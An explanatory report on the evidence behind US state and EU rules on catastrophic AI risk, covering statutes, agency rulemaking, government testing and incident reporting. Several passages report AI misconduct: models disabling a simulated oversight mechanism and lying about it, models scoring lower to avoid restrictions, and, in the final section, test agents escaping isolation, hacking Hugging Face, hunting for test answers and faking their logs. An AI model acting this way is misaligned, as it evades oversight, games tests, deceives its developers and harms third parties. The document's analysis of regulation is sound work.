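# The Evidence Behind Rules on Catastrophic and Misuse Risks from AI

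## Which risks are at issue, and what counts as evidence for a rule

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write software, answer questions in science and medicine, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023, governments have started to write rules against the worst things these models might do or help a person do. Lawmakers are concerned about events such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, a very large cyberattack, or a model escaping its operators' control. California enacted a statute in September 2025, New York has one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union regulates these models under its AI Act.

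Most of these events have not happened, at least not on the scale that the laws describe. A regulator writing a rule on AI and pathogens therefore has no equivalent of the crash statistics available for a rule on car brakes. The regulator must instead decide how strongly test scores, laboratory experiments, forecasts and arguments support the rule.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It separates malicious use (misuse risk), where a person sets out to do harm with a model, from malfunctions, where the model does harm that nobody intended. Malfunctions include loss of control, a term the report reserves for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report also describes systemic risks,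 such as job losses from wide adoption, which the California and New York statutes don't cover. Under the EU's AI Act, however, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, which is close to what the American statutes call catastrophic risk.

### What California and New York count as catastrophic

California's law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, draws the line by casualties and by money. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, has the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the use of that model, will "materially contribute" to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the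 model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, in a human, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly's version of the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats this definition almost word for word. The legal news service Mondaq reports the same thresholds in the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026.

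Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. The heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The two statutes leave out several harms that a newcomer would expect them to cover. Where a person stays in charge throughout, the statutes cover little beyond weapons. The clause on cyberattacks applies only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid therefore falls outside the definition, however large the damage, unless the model also evades someone's control. Yet this kind of assisted attack is among the better documented harms. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal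 groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

The single-incident test excludes harm that accumulates across incidents, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet it, even though together they cost $2 billion. The states also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The last exclusion makes the definition depend on marginal risk, which is the danger that a model adds to what a search engine already offers.

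Models below the computing threshold can also be dangerous. Some specialised biological tools can design toxins or help design pathogens, and a tool built for that narrow purpose is not a foundation model. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. They ordered a yearly review of the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, starting by January 1, 2027, but did not include the definition of catastrophic risk. Neither legislature explained in its findings why it set the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty people or a billion dollars.

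### Five claims that a rule depends on

To support a rule against any of these harms, a regulator has to make good on a chain of claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. A model has a capability that matters for the harm.
2. Someone can and will use that capability, or the model acts unasked.
3. Safeguards fail, both those inside the model and those outside it.
4. Harm follows that would not have happened anyway.
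5. The proposed rule would reduce that harm.

In rough arithmetic, the harm that a rule prevents is a product:

*P(capability) × P(use, given capability) × P(safeguards fail, given use) × expected extra harm × share of that harm the rule removes*

Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their errors. If an analyst's estimates of the first four terms are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. If the last term is zero because developers would behave as before, the rule prevents nothing, no matter how dangerous the model is.

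**Capability** is what an evaluator can observe most directly, by giving the model tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 the best models approached or exceeded expert scores on a range of tests designed to resemble work on biological and chemical weapons. A high score is better evidence than a low one, because a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the test failed to draw out its ability. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Several developers faced this uncertainty in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would help novices build such weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

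**Use** is easier to observe for some harms than for others. Security teams see attackers using models in real intrusions. Nobody has a comparable view of the people who might attempt a biological attack, who are presumably few and secretive, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how far the need for materials still holds such people back. For a model that acts unasked, they replace human intent with two conditions: the model must have a propensity to use its capabilities against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. A company can observe the opportunity because it knows which permissions and systems it gave the model, but propensity is harder to observe. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This shows that the behaviour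 can occur under a leading instruction, but how often it would occur without one has to be inferred.

**Safeguards** can be tested by attacking them, and the attacks often succeed. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Where a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can strip the safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies. But a real attack must also get past barriers outside the model, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers have to model whether all the layers would fail together. A failed search for weaknesses does not settle the question either, because testers with little access or time miss flaws.

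**Harm** on the scale the statutes address is almost entirely inferred. Bengio and colleagues describe comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development as rare, expensive and restricted by law and ethics, because no one can carry such an experiment through to actual harm. To estimate the model's contribution, the analyst also has to subtract what the attacker would have managed without it, which no one observes even after an attack.

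**The effect of the rule** gets the least attention, and the evidence for it is thin. Judging it requires comparing what happens with the rule to what would happen without it. Several leading companies voluntarily adopted common safety measures before any law required them, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these measures work over the long term. They were also cautious about the new transparency and incident-reporting laws, which were too recent to judge.

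A regulator therefore has observations for the early claims and mostly reasoning for the later ones. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that reasoning should count as evidence. They say medicine can insist on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are strong, but the science of AI evaluation is immature, so policymakers should also draw on modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, and not only on observed harms. The argument is persuasive up to a point, since a rule that waited for an observed catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. However, a simulation's results depend on its builders' assumptions, and a historical comparison depends on who picks the history. Bommasani and colleagues also note that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm, and admitting more kinds of evidence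 does not by itself narrow that disagreement.

### Statutes, agency rules, codes and executive orders

How much of the chain a government must prove depends on the legal form of the rule.

A **statute** comes from an elected legislature. American legislatures generally don't have to give courts studies supporting a law, and judges mainly consider whether it breaches the constitution. California compiled evidence anyway. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead the work that became Bommasani and colleagues' report. The legislature cited that report in the findings of SB 53, along with testimony from its own hearings. The key finding is only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, with no estimate of how likely this is. New York's findings follow California's closely,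 even listing wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, but omit the sentence that cites the expert report. The New York governor's stated objection to the first version was about how it was drafted, not about how dangerous AI is. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

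Such modest findings may be enough to justify a law that mainly requires disclosure. Its supporters need to show that the public and the government lack information and that reports would provide some of it. They do not have to show that disclosure alone prevents attacks. California's legislators did not claim that it does, and they wrote that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

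An **agency rule** comes from officials who have only the power that a statute gives them. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the whole act, including, as Mondaq notes, additional reporting or publication requirements. California's provision for regulations is much narrower and lets its Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers can follow instead of the state's. Federal agencies face the heaviest demands on evidence, because a court can set a rule aside if the agency did not reason adequately from its rulemaking record, which contains the studies, data and comments on which the rule rests. The agency has to connect the danger to the particular duty it imposes and cannot rely on concern alone.

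The EU's **code of practice** for general-purpose AI is voluntary, while the AI Act imposes the binding duties. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act. Because the Act has already settled whether the risk justifies any duty at all, the code's drafters mainly have to decide whether a given measure is a sound and workable way to carry the duty out.

An **executive directive** is an instruction from a president or governor, chiefly to the government's own agencies. It needs legal authority more than a scientific record, and a successor can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered foundation models and is no longer in force. In Order N-12-23, Governor Newsom told California's agencies to evaluate their existing powers. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a June 2026 order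 in which President Trump set up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models. An order like that requires little evidence in advance, and the tests may produce evidence about capability.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's position the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early risks "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They attribute the dilemma to gaps in the science and to developers knowing things about their models that outsiders do not. Their report recommends no particular policy, and scholars disagree about whether it is worse to act too early or wait too long.

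This is harder than ordinary uncertainty because the evidence goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Later in 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, described risks that had once been hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns". Models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Neither example amounts to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but a regulator who stopped reviewing evidence in December 2025 would have missed both.

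Regulators would have to wait a very long time to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes by counting them. Suppose no incident has crossed the statutory line in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three every four years. The chance of seeing none in four years would be 67% if the true rate were one per decade, 96% if it were one per century, and 99.6% if it were one per millennium. These rates call for very different policies, but four years of data are barely enough to distinguish them. To rule out a rate above one per century at the same confidence, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.

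Models, attackers and safeguards would also have to stay the same throughout those 300 years, but the best systems improve from month to month. The count is even less informative because events differ in severity. One event that kills fifty thousand people outweighs hundreds at the fifty-person threshold, and an average over a period without such an event does not account for it.

Counting does work for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud, and it can work for warning signs. This is part of the reasoning behind SB 53, under which developers disclose how they manage risk and report certain incidents to the state. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later rules. A growing number of reported incidents would show that models do dangerous things outside the laboratory. But to estimate the probability of a mass-casualty attack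 from these reports, an analyst would still have to estimate how often such incidents turn into disasters, and there is no count of that.

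## How governments assemble the record

Officials who want evidence for a rule on frontier models have four main ways to get it. They can publish a draft rule and invite criticism, commission a panel of experts, rely on an international review of the science, or test the models themselves. These methods differ greatly in how much an outsider can check.

### Notice and comment: the 2024 reporting proposal

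US federal agencies make most of their rules by notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft with its reasons, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began this process for a rule on frontier models.

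President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected this data through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register, would have required reports every quarter. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the next six months would email BIS, which would reply with questions. The company would then have 30 days to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find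 dangerous behaviour. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second would also report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training-run threshold in about twelve days.

BIS took its authority from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support the national defence. Because the statute concerns national defence, BIS argued first that defence manufacturers would need these models, so the government had to know how many firms were developing them and whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It argued last that the government should prepare for hostile states or groups using a model to develop biological weapons or find software vulnerabilities. As evidence, BIS cited mostly company web pages about products such as AI-piloted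 aircraft, and it cited no study of misuse.

The survey answers might have filled that gap, but the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS had questioned the developers months earlier, but because of this restriction it told the public nothing about their answers on dangerous capabilities. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and wrote that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so readers of the proposal could not tell whether it applied to anyone yet.

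Commenters had 30 days to respond. The legal objection came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, which argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute and that BIS was stretching it to cover peacetime supervision of private companies. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought this was a fair policy complaint but a weak legal argument. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes such as supplying California with natural gas. He acknowledged that collecting information indefinitely was new, since agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys. He also expected no lawsuit, because the companies best placed to sue had accepted the basic idea. Anthropic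 asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

SIIA (2024), the trade association for software and information companies, disputed BIS's estimate of how much time reporting would take. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which for 15 companies comes to about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. SIIA replied that its members' experience suggested considerably more, but it gave no figure of its own. BIS had not shown how it calculated its estimate either.

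A more substantial disagreement concerned the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because an efficient small model may be more dangerous than a wasteful large one. It wanted BIS to base the threshold on performance. It also pointed out that open-source projects, with many informal contributors, often have no clear owner who could file a report. The criticism of computing power is correct as far as it goes, but BIS wanted notice of training runs up to six months ahead, when a company knows how much computing it plans to use but has no model to test. A performance test could work as a second trigger after training, but it could not replace the computing threshold.

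Commenters also disagreed about how much test data BIS should receive. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for raw red-team results, including the anomalies that companies tend to discard, and for anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and conflicts of interest. He argued that averages hide rare results. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous request in only 0.5% of attempts, a person who tries 500 times still has about a 92% chance of getting at least one such answer, assuming the attempts are independent. SIIA warned that BIS would receive more data than it could interpret, and stressed that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was still young. Both concerns are reasonable. Raw data are useful only if BIS also hires people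 who can interpret them, and the proposal did not address staffing.

BIS also did not plan to routinely check whether the companies' answers were true. It could send back incomplete answers, and Bullock noted that breaking the rule could bring civil and criminal penalties. But each company would choose, run and write up its own tests. To address this, Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees to contradict their employer's report, and a registry of large collections of AI chips that officials could compare with developers' declarations.

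Bullock wrote in October 2024 that the reporting requirements were here to stay unless the next administration changed course. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not issued a final rule by then. A proposed rule is not binding, and an agency has to respond to comments only when it issues a final rule, so BIS never answered the objections. They remain in the public file without a government response, and the survey answers have never been made public.

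### California's panel and its legislative file

A state legislature can use an expert panel's work and does not have to reply in writing to its critics. Governor Newsom's panel was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They and their co-authors reviewed published work and ran no tests of their own. They released a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks, and published the final report in June.

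The panel accepted other kinds of evidence in place of observed harm, and it relied heavily on case histories. It concluded from the early internet that design choices made before security seemed urgent become very hard to reverse. Tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them, and oil companies had forecast global warming internally while publicly casting doubt on the science. The panel used these two cases to support its central recommendation, which was to make developers disclose more and let outsiders verify what they disclose. It also used the oil companies' forecasts to argue for modelling, because they had predicted a harm fairly accurately decades before it became obvious. The evidence most directly about AI came from adversarial testing.

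In all three histories, the early warnings turned out to be right. The histories are therefore good evidence of how companies behave when they hold damaging information, but they don't show how often early warnings about new technologies prove correct. In the mid-1970s, biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create dangerous new microbes. The worst fears did not come true, and regulators later relaxed their rules. A panel that had started from that case might still have recommended disclosure, but with less urgency.

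The public comments served as a partial outside check on the draft, which the authors then updated. In June they wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown since March. They took no position on any particular bill and left legislators to turn the recommendations into legal duties.

Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote a background paper for legislators, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), before a hearing in May 2025. The staff could list documented failures of automated decision systems, which are simpler tools that score people or predict events. Toronto, for example, used a tool to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe, and the beaches stayed open on 64% of the unsafe days. For frontier models, the staff had research findings on deceptive behaviour and help with weapons, and developers' claims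 about what was coming. They called the risks "for the moment, speculative and remote" and the possible consequences catastrophic or even existential.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the panel reported, he added the transparency duties that now make up most of the bill. Committee staff wrote an analysis for each hearing, setting out existing law, the arguments on both sides and the organisations supporting or opposing the bill. Opponents and other committees check these analyses, mainly for cost and drafting problems, but nobody peer reviews them.

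The panel had recommended whistleblower protections, public disclosure, reporting of adverse events and independent evaluation. SB 53 contains versions of the first three. The July text also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The panel's report does not explain the removal, since it presented independent evaluation as one of the main ways to check what developers say. A legislature may drop a recommendation because of cost or politics, and it need not reconcile the result with the evidence it cites. The California record is therefore much more useful for tracing the law's ideas to their sources than for learning why lawmakers left some of the panel's advice out.

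### The international review of the science

The survey by Bengio and colleagues, which both regulators and panels cite, informs rules only indirectly. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025 because a yearly report was not keeping up with the development of the models.

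More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report. A writing team drafts the chapters from published research, then receives comments from outside reviewers and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The chair and the writers decide on the final text. In contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line at the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The AI report's process protects it from governments that dislike a finding. It also means that no government has committed itself to the conclusions, so officials who cite them are relying on the judgement of scientists.

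The writers cannot rely on peer-reviewed journals alone, because much of the important work appears first as preprints or in documents that developers publish with their models. In the 2025 edition, they put an asterisk in the reference list beside anything that came from an AI company and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. Readers can therefore see how much a passage relies on the industry's own account. Tests that companies ran but never published are missing from the review, which could bias it in either direction, since a company might withhold an alarming result or not bother to write up a reassuring one.

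The IPCC also has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio and colleagues instead use ordinary phrases such as "limited evidence", and they list the main gaps in the evidence on each topic. They describe the range of opinion where specialists disagree, without trying to resolve it. For instance, they report that some experts think loss of control is plausible and others dismiss it.

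This is honest, since a numerical scale might make guesses look more precise than they are, but it makes the report hard to use in calculations. To estimate the harm that a rule would prevent, an analyst needs a probability that safeguards fail, and "limited evidence" is consistent with 1% or 30%. Two agencies could use numbers that far apart and both cite the same paragraph accurately. The report is better suited to showing that a concern has scientific support and identifying which link in the argument has the least evidence.

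### Government testing and the classified benchmark

Some governments test models themselves, so they no longer depend entirely on what developers publish. In the United States, the main body doing this has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release since 2024. Many other leading developers agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work and publishes some of its findings.

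Both bodies can test only with a developer's agreement. Developers can legally refuse, or negotiate how much time and access the testers get. There is a strong reason for governments to do this work, since their staff can bring knowledge of weapons and hostile states that a company lacks. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements between NIST and the two American companies did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The agreements also did not cover every frontier developer.

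In June 2026 President Trump moved the most consequential federal testing into the classified world. Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The process works in three steps:

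1. Officials assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together.

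Participation is voluntary, and the president wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a licensing requirement. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order has no equivalent for biological weapons, which take up much of the argument for state laws, or for loss of control. NIST, the parent of the civilian testing centre, consults on the design of the process, while an intelligence agency makes the decision. The order does not require any report to Congress or the public on what the tests find.

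Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished the voluntary framework on time and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The White House then declined to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

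Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and leaves out open models. If this is right, the government will gather the least evidence on open models, whose safeguards are easiest to remove and whose release nobody can undo.

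Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train a model on published questions and inflate its score, and a detailed test of hacking ability might teach hacking. But officials could publish how they set the threshold, how often repeated tests of one model agree, and how many models they have assessed without revealing any questions. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued for strengthening the order and objected to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Secrecy also limits the benchmark's use as support for a binding rule, because commenters could not examine the results, just as they could not examine the BIS survey.

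The US government has already restricted a model without any published test. By early July 2026, the government had made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The libertarian Cato Institute says officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down. Anthropic also said that officials had helped to test the model and had assured the company it was safe. According to Cato, the government based its justification on verbal evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), and found no formal testing or agreed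 threshold behind the decision.

Both accounts come from critics of the decision, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. Outsiders cannot tell whether a decision rests on secret evidence or on very little evidence. Cato's analysts, who oppose licensing for AI, concluded that the informal process was in some ways worse than a licensing agency, because an agency would at least have to give reasons that a company could challenge on appeal.

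Federal bodies have published more since then, though mostly guidance. In July NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On October 16 NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. By then the administration had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

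The October document may matter most for its definitions, which could let officials compare incidents across companies if developers adopt the same terms. The agencies define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, and they also define near-misses. The definition of a control incident excludes cases where an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in its input, because the agencies consider those actions instructed. A count of control incidents would therefore miss some of the misuse that also concerns regulators.

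More evidence may come from a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. They promised internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews. On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report should arrive in early February 2027, counting from the president's announcement on October 4.

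## What developers must report, and what regulators still cannot see

Developers run most of the tests on frontier models and usually see failures first, so governments have begun requiring them to report what they find. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Article 55 of the AI Act sets the main duties in the EU.

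### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with its reasons. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the part outside evaluators played.

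The legislature let each company decide most of what goes into its framework, but the attorney general can seek a fine if the company doesn't follow it. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to "consider" further safeguards is hard to break.

Developers send two kinds of report only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

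Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 was also the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

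Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

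| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
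| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

EU rules give the regulator more access to information than California's do, but give the public less. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. In California, the public can read a company's framework, but the state government mostly receives summaries.

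### The Hugging Face break-in under California law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). For the test, the company had switched off safeguards that would normally block high-risk hacking. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

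About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be seeking the answers to the cybersecurity test.

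A model escaped its developer's control and attacked another company without anyone asking it to. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and the attack fits badly into all of them:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody has reported an injury from the July attack.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm would also have to cross the 50-casualty or $1 billion line.
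3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, again with no reported injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If nobody has been hurt and the damage does not exceed $1 billion, only the last category can apply, and whether it does is debatable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations does not obviously apply. A lawyer for the company could answer that anyone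 who runs a hacking test is inviting the agents to get past controls. The parties would then have to argue about whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. The legislature did not define that phrase or say what the increase should be measured against.

Cal OES decided that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". METR's report made the falsified logs public in late August. Cal OES may already have known about them, but outsiders who accepted Snow's answer at the time lacked the facts most relevant to the fourth category. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

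The gap comes partly from changes legislators made to the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change narrowed certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". The narrowing was uneven, because SB 53's whistleblower protections count theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property, while under the reporting duty such a theft must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Requiring harm is reasonable in that it spares officials many trivial reports. But most of the events that are informative about rare disasters stop short of injury, and this definition leaves out nearly all of them.

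Cal OES could also have learned of the attack through the regular summaries of internal risk, which cover models that a company has not released. SB 53 requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight. If OpenAI assessed what the July attack implied about catastrophic risk, it should have sent the state a summary. But companies must summarize only the assessments they have made, and the summaries are confidential.

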